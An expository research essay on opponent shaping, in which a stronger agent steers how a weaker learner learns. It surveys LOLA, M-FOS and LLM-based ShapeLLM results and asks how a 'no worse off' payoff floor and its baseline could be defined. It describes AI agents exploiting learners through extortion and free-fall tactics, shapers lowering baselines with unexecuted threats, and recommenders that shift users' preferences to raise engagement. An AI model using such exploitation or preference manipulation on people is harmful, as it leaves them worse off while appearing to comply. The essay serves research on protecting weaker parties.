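# Guaranteeing that a learner shaped by a stronger agent ends up no worse off

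## Why a shaped learner may need a payoff floor

Opponent shaping is a group of machine learning techniques by which one agent, the *shaper*, influences how another agent, the *learner*, learns. An ordinary game-playing agent takes the other side's behaviour as given and looks for a good reply, whereas a shaper chooses its actions partly for what the learner will learn from them. The learner is the weaker party, and it updates its behaviour from experience without modelling the shaper's plan. Its *learning rule* is the procedure that turns its experience into its next policy (a rule for choosing actions).

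Shaping can leave the learner better or worse off than it would otherwise have been. A *payoff floor* is a constraint on the shaper meant to prevent the learner from ending up worse off. The shaper may still influence what the learner learns for its own gain, as long as the learner earns at least what it would have earned without that influence.

### Two agents on two time scales

Most research on shaping starts from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round to cooperate or defect. In one common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore earns a player one more point in any single round, whatever the other player does. Researchers use the term "naive learner" for an agent that treats the other player as a fixed part of its environment, and two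 naive learners usually drift into mutual defection.

Suppose the two agents play in episodes of 20 rounds. After each episode, the learner adjusts its policy towards whatever earned it more points. The shaper revises its own policy only after seeing several of these adjustments, and it tries to maximize its total points across all the episodes. It can accept a poor episode if it gains enough from the learner's next policy to make up for it. For instance, it might reward cooperation for a while so that the learner cooperates more, and then start to defect.

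### Two families of shaping methods

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) sorts shaping methods into two families. In the first, the shaper includes the learner's update in its calculations, while in the second it plans over many of the learner's updates and learns by trial and error how its actions affect them.

The first family began with LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Here $\theta_1$ is the shaper's policy, $\theta_2$ is the learner's, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are their expected returns. A naive learner takes a small step $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ in the direction that raises its own return. A LOLA agent maximises $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$, its return after the learner takes that step. Because the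 step depends on $\theta_1$, the agent can differentiate through it to calculate how changing its own policy would affect the learner's next update.

Foerster and colleagues tested this on a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Two naive learners averaged −1.99 each. Replacing one of them with a LOLA agent raised both averages, to −1.28 for the LOLA agent, the shaper, and −1.54 for the remaining naive learner.

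LOLA requires the learner's update rule and looks only one update ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both limits with M-FOS, the best-known member of the second family. M-FOS treats a whole episode as one move in a larger game, whose state consists of both players' current policies. The learner's updates become part of the environment, so a general-purpose optimiser can search for behaviour that gives the shaper a high payoff over 100 updates.

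The longer horizon changed the result for the learner. A naive learner averaged −2.14 against M-FOS, which averaged −0.51, while two naive learners playing each other averaged −1.98. A player that defects in every round can never average below −2, so the learner would have done better by always defecting than by learning. Lu and colleagues attribute the loss to the learner's slow adaptation. M-FOS played tit-for-tat, copying the learner's last move, until the learner was cooperating enough. It then alternated between a partly cooperative policy and defection, and the learner, which updated its policy in small steps, never caught up.

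The naive learner's −2.14 came from playing a version of M-FOS optimised with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper's appendix also reports a version optimised with a genetic algorithm. That version earned less (−0.745), and the naive learner got −1.69, above the −1.98 it could expect against another naive learner. The game and the shaper's objective were the same in both versions, so changing the optimiser was enough to turn a harmed learner into one that benefited. This suggests that the description of a shaping method alone does not show whether a learner will be safe.

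*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) later found that shaping again hurt learners in one game and helped them in another. The paper introduced Shaper, an algorithm that reduces M-FOS to a single network with a memory that persists from one episode to the next. In CoinGame, where a player loses points when the other player takes its coins, naive learners averaged −3.35 per episode against Shaper, compared with between −0.3 and 0.26 against other naive agents. In a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper raised the learner's average to 21.49, from between 5.56 and 6.96.

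### Shaping between language models

Neither family transferred directly to large language models. The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, and Shaper depends on a kind of recurrent memory that these models lack. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used Advantage Alignment, a relative of LOLA that needs less computation. It reweights the ordinary training signal. When an agent has recently done well, training reinforces those of its actions that also help the other player, and when it has done badly, training discourages them. Piche and colleagues report that the resulting agents resisted exploitation and guided learning opponents towards mutually beneficial play.

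*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) took the second route with a method called ShapeLLM. The shaper and learner both started from gemma-2-2b-it, a small open language model, and trained with PPO. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds, in five parallel games. The learner saw the rules and the previous round's moves, and it updated after every episode. The shaper also saw a running count of how often each pair of moves had occurred since the trial began. It updated only when the trial ended, using its total reward from all five episodes.

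After training, each pair played 100 more games. The table gives the average points per round that Garcia Segura and colleagues report for those games. The first column of numbers is for pairs of naive learners.

| Game | Learner without a shaper | Learner with a shaper | Shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 0.10 | 3.96 |
| Matching pennies | 0.03 | −0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 1.01 | 2.98 |
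| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a shaper that favours mutual cooperation | 1.00 | 2.86 | 5.88 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's average payoff was very close to the maximum of 4. The two average payoffs imply that the learner cooperated in at least 96% of rounds while the shaper almost always defected. Early in training, both had cooperated often. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally let it dwindle.

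Two checks make it hard to attribute this result to luck. Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the experiment with learners whose initial probability of cooperating was about 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and these learners ended with 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 points per round, respectively. They also gave one of two naive learners a count of past moves within the current episode, but not the shaper's longer horizon. Both still finished at 1.00, so the extra information alone did not produce the exploitation.

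In Stag Hunt, by contrast, the outcome the shaper wanted was also good for the learner. Players get 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets nothing and the other gets 3. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, the worse of the two stable outcomes. With a shaper present, runs consistently settled on stag.

The last row of the table shows that the shaper's own reward can determine whether the same technique helps or harms the learner. Garcia Segura and colleagues returned to the prisoner's dilemma and raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, but left the learner's payoffs unchanged. The learner's payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86, whereas under the original rewards it had fallen to 0.10.

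Rewarding the shaper for the group's payoff can help the group, but it does not guarantee that the learner ends up no worse off. *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, an article from the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that M-FOS steers its co-players into full cooperation when its reward is the average payoff of all players. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, likewise use Advantage Alignment to raise the total wealth of a simulated market under climate risk. But a total can rise while one party loses. For example, if the shaper gains ten points and the learner loses one, the sum rises by nine. The shaper can also be the one that loses, as when Garcia Segura and colleagues rewarded their shaper with the sum of both payoffs and play moved to an outcome in which the shaper cooperated and the learner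 defected. A payoff floor instead leaves the shaper's goal unchanged and restricts what the shaper may do to the learner in pursuit of it.

It is unclear how far the ShapeLLM results generalise, because they come from one small model choosing between two one-word moves. Some evidence suggests, though, that the vulnerability does not depend on this particular way of learning. Weis and colleagues trained a sequence model to adapt to its opponent within a single 100-round game, then froze its weights. The model could then learn only by adapting within the game, and a second agent still learned to extort it. When two extorting agents met, their efforts to shape each other pushed both towards cooperation, but a learner that cannot shape back lacks this protection.

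### Stating the floor

Let the learner begin with policy $\theta_1$ and update by a learning rule $U$, so that $\theta_{e+1} = U(\theta_e, h_e)$, where $h_e$ is its experience in episode $e$. Write $R_e(\pi)$ for the learner's payoff in episode $e$ when the shaper follows policy $\pi$. Write $R_e(b)$ for its payoff in the same episode under the *baseline* $b$, the specified situation that counts as "no influence" (a phrase that turns out to be hard to pin down). Over a learning period of $N$ episodes, the floor requires

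$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{e=1}^{N} R_e(\pi)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{e=1}^{N} R_e(b)\right] - \varepsilon .$$

The sum on the right is the *uninfluenced payoff*, and $\varepsilon$ is a stated tolerance, which may be zero. Because of the expectations, the guarantee holds on average but not necessarily for every learner.

One side of the inequality uses the policies the learner passes through under the shaper, and the other uses those it would have passed through under the baseline, called the *counterfactual trajectory*. Calculating what the learner's actual policies would have earned against a harmless partner is therefore not enough, because the learner would have learned different policies without the shaper.

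The floor also applies to the learner's total payoff, and payoffs at the end of training can be a misleading guide to that total. Suppose a learner would earn 1 point per round under the baseline. A shaper cooperates with it for six episodes of 20 rounds, during which it earns 3 points per round, and then holds it to 0.10 points per round, the figure from the ShapeLLM experiment. After six episodes the learner is 240 points ahead. It then loses 18 points per episode relative to the baseline, so with zero tolerance the floor still holds after episode 19 and fails at episode 20. If the total were counted only through episode 19, the shaper would comply yet leave the learner with a policy that earns far less than the baseline. The period $N$ therefore has to last as long as the learner keeps using what it has learned.

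The figures in the ShapeLLM table describe play after training, so for the same reason they do not quite show whether the shaper broke a floor during training. They do show that the prisoner's dilemma learner would eventually fall behind any such total if both pairs kept playing as they did at the end. The M-FOS scores are closer to what the floor measures because they average over all the updates.

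The inequality does not require a fair division. The naive learner paired with LOLA earned −1.54 while LOLA earned −1.28, but the learner would still pass easily because it earned −1.99 when paired with another naive learner. Even extortion, in the technical sense of a strategy that makes cooperation the learner's best reply but gives the extorter most of the gains, can satisfy a floor set at the payoff for mutual defection.

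### How regret differs from a shortfall below the floor

*Regret* is a standard measure in learning theory of how badly a learner has done. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) defines it as how much more the best single fixed action would have earned than the learner did, against the moves the other side actually made.

In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the shaper might cooperate in four and defect in six while the learner always cooperates. The learner earns 4 × 3 = 12 points. If it had always defected against the same moves, it would have earned 4 × 4 + 6 × 1 = 22. Its regret is therefore 10 points, or 1 per round.

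A *no-regret learner* has an average regret per round that goes to zero over time, whatever the other side does, though it can still be high early on. Hartline bounds this average for exponential weights, a common algorithm that shifts probability towards actions with higher past payoffs. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 4, the bound is about 0.67 points per round after 100 rounds and 0.07 after 10,000.

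A *mean-based learner* rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is clearly below that of the best action. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) defines this precisely using a small number $\gamma$ that shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. Once an action trails another by more than $\gamma T$ points in total, the learner plays the trailing action with probability at most $\gamma$. In the example, defection leads cooperation by 22 to 12, so a mean-based learner would rarely cooperate in round eleven. Exponential weights is both mean-based and no-regret.

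The ShapeLLM learner did very badly by this measure. Defection always scores one point more than cooperation in that game, so a learner that cooperates in at least 96% of rounds has a regret of at least 0.96 per round. A no-regret learner would have shifted to defection and secured about 1 point per round in the long run.

But a learner with low regret can still fall below the floor, because regret is calculated with the shaper's moves held fixed. Suppose that under the baseline the other player would have played tit-for-tat and the learner would have learned to cooperate, earning 3 points per round. If the shaper instead defects in every round and the learner does too, the learner earns 1 point per round. Its regret is zero, because defecting was the best response to the shaper's moves. A floor has to count the 2 points per round that the learner lost because the shaper chose those moves.

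### What existing methods leave open

No method in the research literature up to November 2026 appears to enforce a payoff floor end to end, from specifying the baseline to holding the shaper to it while the learner is still learning. Recent work offers related guarantees. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) examines which algorithms a learner can use without its predictability giving the other player an advantage. This kind of protection caps the stronger party's gain, which is not the same as capping the weaker party's loss. It can also fail when there are several learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) gives an example in which one optimiser can jointly manipulate two learners, even though each has a guarantee stronger than no-regret.

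A closer idea is the safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that leaves every player better off however the original would have gone. In an example from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), the players settle their dispute through a substitute game that turns an original payoff of $v$ into $0.5v + 2.5$, which is higher whenever $v$ is below 5. Nobody needs to know $v$ in advance, which is attractive when the uninfluenced payoff is so hard to observe. However, the argument assumes that the players would play the substitute exactly as they would have played the original. A shaper works by changing how the learner plays, so that assumption would need its own defence before the guarantee could serve as a floor.

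## Choosing the no-influence baseline

So far the baseline $b$ has meant "no influence", which is too vague to compute with. In a two-player game, someone has to make the other player's moves, and those moves affect what the learner learns. A partner that always defects will teach the learner to defect, even though it plans nothing. The baseline therefore has to specify a partner or a way to do without one, and this choice can change whether the same shaper counts as leaving the learner worse off.

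Defining harm also requires choosing a baseline. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start from the view that an action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. They compare the action with a chosen default action or policy, which need not be doing nothing. The default might be a placebo when assessing the harm done by a medicine, or standard clinical practice when assessing a negligent medical decision. Choosing a default is partly a judgement about what the affected party could reasonably expect, so it cannot be based on data alone.

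### Five candidates

The simplest baseline is how the learner would do without the shaper. Economists usually call this an *outside option*, meaning what a party gets by refusing to deal. It suits a learner that has something else to do, such as a worker with another job offer. It is hard to apply to many of the games in shaping research, such as the prisoner's dilemma, because they have no move that amounts to staying away. It is also hard to apply to a recommender system, which must show its users something. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) approximated having no recommender by using one that picks items at random.

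Even where the stronger agent's absence makes sense as a baseline, it can set the floor too high. A learner alone on the CoinGame board would never lose points to a rival, so an ordinary competitor that isn't trying to shape the learner could push it below the floor.

A second option is to replace the shaper with a partner that follows a fixed policy. This comparison is reproducible, but the baseline depends heavily on which policy is chosen. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a learner that finds its best reply earns 4 points per round against a partner that always cooperates, 3 against tit-for-tat and 1 against a partner that always defects. In Stag Hunt, the baseline also ranges from 1 to 4. If the fixed partner always hunted stag, the baseline would be 4, and the ShapeLLM shaper that raised its learner from 1.30 to 3.96 would fall just short of it.

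Most shaping experiments instead compare the shaper with a naive learner. This is probably the closest match to what "shaping" means, because the two partners can share the same game and rewards and differ only in whether they anticipate the other agent's learning. The baseline varies between naive pairs, though. In CoinGame, a naive learner's average depended on which naive agent it met. The Stag Hunt average of 1.30 mixes many pairs that settled on hare with a few that presumably reached stag. Naive learners also tend to do badly together in the prisoner's dilemma, so the baseline there is easy to meet.

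Another baseline lets the shaper choose the fixed behaviour that serves it best and then holds it to that choice. Under these *best static terms*, the shaper may use its bargaining position but cannot profit from changing its behaviour as the learner adapts. This baseline is convenient to calculate because, in the long run, a no-regret learner facing constant terms does about as well as a player that picks the best reply.

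But static terms can be harsh if they include rules that react to the learner's moves, because an extortionate rule can be a fixed policy. Suppose the learner always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and the shaper cooperates in a third of rounds. The learner then averages 1 point and the shaper 3.67. A fixed extortionate rule can come close to this split.

The last candidate is the learner's *guaranteed minimum*, the most it can secure whatever the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because a player that always defects never gets less. Calculating it requires only the payoff table, not a guess about how a partner would behave. But it is a low floor, since a learner that responds well earns at least this much against any partner. In the ShapeLLM version of Chicken, the learner's average payoff fell from 2.00 to 1.01 when it met a shaper. The reported scores imply that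 a player who always gives way gets about 1 there, so the shaper would have met this baseline despite halving the learner's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, both ShapeLLM and the PPO version of M-FOS pushed the learner below its guaranteed minimum.

### A contract that meets one floor and breaks another

The choice of baseline matters even among baselines of the same type. In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) study a principal who repeatedly pays an agent to work on a project. The principal knows how the agent learns and can change the pay over time, so the principal is the shaper and the agent is the learner.

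In each round the learner chooses how much effort to make. The project then succeeds or fails, and success is worth 1 to the principal. The principal pays the learner a share $\alpha$ of that value for success and nothing for failure. If the effort costs the learner $c$ and the project succeeds with probability $p$, the learner's expected payoff is $\alpha p - c$ and the principal's is $(1-\alpha)p$. These sum to $p - c$ for any $\alpha$.

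| Learner's effort | Cost | Chance of success | Learner's payoff if $\alpha = 2/3$ | Learner's payoff if $\alpha = 1/3$ | Learner's payoff if $\alpha = 0$ | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| Full | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 | −1/6 | −1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose first that the principal never changes the pay. At $\alpha = 1/3$ the learner is indifferent between no effort and moderate effort, and a tiny increase makes it choose moderate effort. The principal then earns $(1 - 1/3) \times 1/2 = 1/3$ per round. At $\alpha = 2/3$ the learner is indifferent between moderate and full effort, and a tiny increase makes it choose full effort, so the principal again earns $(1 - 2/3) \times 1 = 1/3$. No other constant pay does better, so the principal has two equally good static contracts.

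Now suppose the principal varies the pay over $T$ rounds against a mean-based learner, which chooses actions based on their total past payoffs.

1. For the first $T/2$ rounds it pays slightly more than 2/3 for success. The learner makes full effort and earns about 1/6 per round, while the principal earns about 1/3.
2. At the halfway point, full effort and moderate effort each have a total past payoff of about $T/2 \times 1/6 = T/12$, and no effort has a total of 0.
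3. The principal then stops paying. Each further round takes 1/2 off the total for full effort but only 1/6 off the total for moderate effort, so the learner soon drops to moderate effort.
4. Moderate effort stays ahead of no effort until its total reaches zero. That takes $(T/12) \div (1/6) = T/2$ rounds, which is all the time that remains.

In the second half, the learner loses 1/6 per round, and the principal collects 1/2 per round without paying anything. Over the whole period, the learner's gains and losses cancel out, and the principal averages $\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{12}$ per round. Guruganesh and colleagues call this a *free-fall contract* because the learner falls through its actions once the pay stops. They prove that when pay is a share of the reward, as here, some free-fall contract is the best the principal can do against a mean-based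 learner.

| Contract | Learner per round | Principal per round | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always pay 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Free-fall | 0 | 5/12 | 5/12 |

If the baseline is the static contract that pays 2/3, the free-fall contract leaves the learner 1/6 per round below the floor. If the baseline is the static contract that pays 1/3, the learner ends up exactly at the floor, so the principal gains an extra 1/12 without making the learner worse off than the baseline. Guruganesh and colleagues describe the principal's added profit in this example as coming at the learner's expense, which is true only relative to the contract that pays 2/3. "The best static terms" does not identify a single baseline here, because the principal is indifferent between the two contracts, while the learner strongly prefers the more generous one.

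Near-ties cause much the same trouble as exact ties, so the problem remains even if exact ties are rare. Guruganesh and colleagues also consider a version in which the most demanding action costs the learner very slightly more. The cheaper contract is then the principal's only best static contract, and the learner's uninfluenced payoff is 0. If that action instead cost very slightly less, the more expensive contract would be the only best one, and the learner's uninfluenced payoff would be about 1/6. Even a small error in measuring the cost could therefore make the floor badly wrong. The baseline has to include a rule for breaking ties and near-ties, and resolving them in the learner's favour seems natural because the rule is meant to protect the learner.

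That choice has a price. Let $L$ and $P$ be the average payoffs of the learner and the principal. Their total never exceeds the 1/2 that full effort produces, so under the stricter floor

$$P \;\leq\; \tfrac{1}{2} - L \;\leq\; \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{6} \;=\; \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The principal already earns 1/3 with a static contract. No scheme lets it gain from how the learner learns without violating the floor. If the floor allows a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ per round, the principal can gain at most $\varepsilon$.

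By the same reasoning, a shaper in any game can gain under a floor only if the baseline leaves some of the possible total unrealised, or if the shaper was initially getting less than its share of the baseline total. Matching pennies has a constant total of zero, so a floor near zero for the learner also caps the shaper near zero, well below the 0.99 that the ShapeLLM shaper earned there. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma leaves much of the possible total unrealised, so a floor of 1 point would still let a shaper average up to 3.67.

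The other baselines all favour the principal in this contract. A learner with no principal earns 0, and its guaranteed minimum is also 0 because it can always make no effort. A naive principal gives much the same result. It takes the learner's effort as given, so it treats pay as pure cost and cuts it to nothing. The learner eventually stops working, and both end up with about 0. The free-fall contract meets all of these floors over the full period, but would fail to meet them if they applied to the second half separately. In some other settings, free-fall contracts leave both sides better off than the best static contract.

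### Influence that never began and influence that stops now

A baseline must also specify the time from which the shaper's influence is removed. It could be what the learner would have earned if the shaper had never influenced it, or what it would earn if the shaper stopped now. The two are the same at the start of the interaction but can differ greatly later.

Research on preventing AI agents from causing unwanted side effects has examined this choice. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from an agent's reward based on how far the world has moved from a baseline state, and they compare three baselines. The *starting state* is how things were when the agent arrived. The *inaction* baseline is how things would be now if the agent had never acted, and the *stepwise inaction* baseline is how things would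 be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm, which matters for shaping. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase breaks when it reaches the end. Just after the action the vase is intact, so the agent gets no penalty for breaking it. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline includes the damage, because the vase would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in the latest step.

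A learner that has become exploitable is like the vase on the belt. In the second half of the free-fall contract, the learner loses 1/6 per round because of what the principal taught it earlier. If "stopping now" means paying nothing from now on, comparing against that baseline shows no loss in any round, because the principal is already paying nothing.

The prisoner's dilemma gives a similar result when the baseline is a partner that always defects. A learner that had faced this partner from the start would have learned to defect and would earn 20 points per episode, whereas the ShapeLLM learner ended up with about 2. If the ShapeLLM learner still cooperated in at least 96% of rounds when the constant defector replaced the shaper, it would earn at most 0.8 per episode at first. The learner is therefore far worse off than if the influence had never begun, but better off than it would be immediately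 after the influence stopped. The shaper could pass a test based on the second comparison in every episode for as long as the learner remained exploitable, and making the learner more exploitable would make the test easier to pass.

*Mechanism Design by a Politician* (2024) describes a comparable case in public finance. A politician proposes a level of some public good, and this period's level becomes the fallback if the parties reject next period's proposal, so each decision affects the next. The paper leaves most of the dynamic problem open, partly because it is unclear in advance which participation constraints will matter.

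Krakovna and colleagues fix the stepwise baseline by comparing the future after the agent's latest action with the future if it had done nothing at that step. In both futures, the agent stays inactive from then on. An action that puts a vase on a conveyor belt is then penalized even if the vase won't break until two steps later.

The same repair works for a payoff floor, at least on paper. Let $W_k$ be the learner's expected total over all $N$ episodes if the shaper acts freely for $k$ episodes and the baseline partner then takes over. $W_0$ is the uninfluenced payoff and $W_N$ is what the learner gets with the shaper present throughout. The difference between them is a sum of single steps:

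$$W_N - W_0 \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left(W_k - W_{k-1}\right).$$

If no step is negative, the learner ends up no worse off than if the influence had never begun. Each step has to count everything the learner would go on to earn, including during the episodes it would spend unlearning what the shaper taught it. That requires a forecast of the learner's recovery at every step, which may be harder to get than a single estimate of $W_0$. Requiring every step to be non-negative is also stricter than the floor, since it rules out a temporary loss that later steps would more than make up for.

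For these reasons, the floor should use the baseline in which influence never began. This baseline has its own weakness, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. In one of their environments, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt. The vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent puts it back after collecting the reward. A payoff floor penalises only shortfalls, so it doesn't give the shaper this reason to undo a benefit. But it doesn't stop a self-interested shaper from taking the benefit back. Under the free-fall contract, for example, the shaper raises the learner's total by $T/12$ and then takes all of it away.

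The starting state is the easiest baseline to measure but the least suitable. It requires only the learner's earnings before the shaper arrived, but learners usually improve with experience, so those earnings understate what they would later have earned without the shaper. If conditions worsen for unrelated reasons, the comparison also counts any resulting loss against the shaper. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant, where an agent penalised for any irreversible change from the starting state takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

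### Lowering the baseline on purpose

A shaper that must leave the learner at least as well off as in the baseline can gain by making the baseline worse. Economists have studied a closely related problem, *endogenous outside options*, where one party affects what the other would get by walking away.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer who offers a worker a contract and also chooses a level of coercion $g$. Coercion here stands for such things as armed guards and the confiscation of identity papers. A worker who refuses the contract receives $\bar{u} - g$, where $\bar{u}$ is the payoff available elsewhere. The contract has to satisfy

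$$\text{expected pay} - \text{expected punishment} - \text{cost of effort} \;\geq\; \bar{u} - g .$$

If effort stays the same, each extra unit of coercion lets the employer cut the wage for success by one unit. The worker still accepts, so the participation constraint holds, but coercion always leaves the worker worse off. The employer need not use the guards on anyone who accepts, because the threat is enough. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call $\bar{u}$ the "intrinsic" outside option and $\bar{u} - g$ the "extrinsic" one. A payoff floor set at the extrinsic option would not protect workers from this employer.

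Even the intrinsic option can suffer if coercion is common. In their model, a worker who escapes meets another coercive employer with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise finds free work worth $\tilde{u}$. If the average level of coercion is $G$, then

$$\bar{u} \;=\; \tilde{u} - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,G .$$

With $\gamma = 1/2$, each unit of coercion in the wider economy lowers $\bar{u}$ by a full unit. Similarly, in a population with many shapers, if the baseline replaces one shaper with a typical partner, and typical partners also shape, the damage done by the others could lower each shaper's floor. The baseline should therefore use a partner that does not shape, even if such partners are rare in practice.

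Threats can hurt the weaker party more than this. *The Role of Outside Options in Auction Design* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2007) gives the example of a developer selling an invention to a large firm. The invention is worth $500{,}000 - 500{,}000c$ dollars to the firm, where $c$ is a cost known only to the firm and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With no threat available, the developer's best price is $250,000. The firm buys half the time, so the developer's expected revenue is $125,000.

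Now suppose the developer can also make the invention open source, which would give the firm a payoff of $100{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000c$. The developer announces that if the firm refuses to buy, it will toss a fair coin to decide between keeping the invention and releasing it. Refusing then gives the firm an average payoff of $50{,}000 - 500{,}000c$. At a price of $450,000, buying gives the firm the same payoff, so it always buys. The developer earns $450,000 without ever releasing the invention.

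Every version of the firm does at least as well by buying as by refusing, but its average payoff is −$200,000, compared with $62,500 when the developer could not make a threat. The two parties' combined payoff rises from $187,500 to $250,000, so neither a participation constraint nor a measure of total welfare would reveal the firm's loss.

The designer of a mechanism can make refusal less attractive without physical or financial tools. *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment* (2022) shows that the designer can relax a participation constraint by arranging for signals that have this effect. The designer can then consider only mechanisms that everyone joins, so an observer would see full participation and no punishment.

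Threats that the shaper never carries out can lower the floor, even though the learner considered here learns from experience and does not model the shaper's plans. Suppose the baseline is whatever the shaper would do if it were not shaping, and this fallback is tit-for-tat. A learner in the prisoner's dilemma would then earn 3 points per round. If the shaper can change its fallback to permanent defection, the uninfluenced payoff drops to 1, and the shaper can take up to 2 points per round from the learner without breaking the floor. The learner never has to face the fallback, because it is used only to calculate the floor. A shaper could also lower the floor by acting on the world directly, for example by driving away the learner's other partners before anyone measures what they were worth.

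The reply is to fix the baseline before training and outside the shaper's control. Dworczak and Muir (2024) analyse such an arrangement in *A mechanism-design approach to property rights*. A designer first gives an agent a menu of rights over some resource, such as a band of radio spectrum. The agent then decides whether to invest in the resource. After that, a principal chooses the terms of trade, which must leave the agent at least as well off as it would be if it exercised any right on the menu. The principal's goals may be quite different from the designer's, but the principal cannot change the menu.

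They also show why such protection should not always be as strong as possible. Full ownership encourages the agent to invest but can block a transfer to someone who would use the resource better. The best menu in their model includes an *option to own*, which lets the agent keep the resource by paying a price set in advance. This option is equivalent to full ownership if the price is zero and to no right at all if the price is very high. Choosing how high to set a payoff floor involves a similar trade-off. In the contract example, the principal gains nothing if the floor is 1/6, and the learner gets none of the gains if it is 0.

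One can fix the baseline as a number, such as 1 point per round, or as a procedure, such as "the average payoff of this learner against this naive algorithm in this environment", which is rerun as conditions change. The shaper cannot alter a number, but the number may become outdated if the world changes for other reasons, as with the starting-state baseline. A procedure stays current, but the shaper can influence the result if it can affect the environment in which someone runs the procedure. A reasonable compromise is to fix the partner, the learner's starting policy and the learner's alternatives as they were before the shaper arrived, and then update the baseline only for changes that the shaper could not have caused. Identifying those changes will sometimes be difficult. The rule also has to hold during training, when no update to the shaper should be able to change the baseline.

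### When shaping changes what the learner wants

All of this assumes that the learner's payoff means the same thing with and without the shaper. That holds in a game with a fixed payoff table. But if the payoff is a person's own satisfaction, the shaper may change the person's standard for judging the outcome.

The recommender study by Carroll and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They simulated users whose preferences drift towards whatever they expect to find engaging. A myopic recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning (RL) to maximise long-run engagement. They scored each recommender's choices by users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They also trained an RL recommender to do well on all three scores together.

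| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run RL trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

If the baseline is the myopic recommender, which does not plan around how its users will change, the ordinary RL recommender scores 1.78 above it by current preferences, but 2.07 below it by initial preferences and 3.10 below it by natural preferences. The recommender trained on all three scores is 0.43 below the baseline by current preferences and comfortably above it by the other two. A floor based on current preferences would therefore reject the gentler system and approve the one that moved its users furthest. The choice of preferences can reverse the verdict, but these results provide little evidence of how often this happens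 with real people, because the users were simulated and Carroll and colleagues built the setting so that manipulation would be rewarded.

No single baseline works well in every case. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) compares eight ways for an AI system to serve someone whose preferences it can influence, and finds serious faults in all of them. In one example, a system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100. After three exposures, his total is +100 by the preferences he had at each moment and −300 by his original ones.

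Relying on initial preferences can also go wrong, although Bob's case makes it look safe. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, even though he would lose 10 points in every period by the preferences he would then have. Such a system would also ignore legitimate changes of mind.

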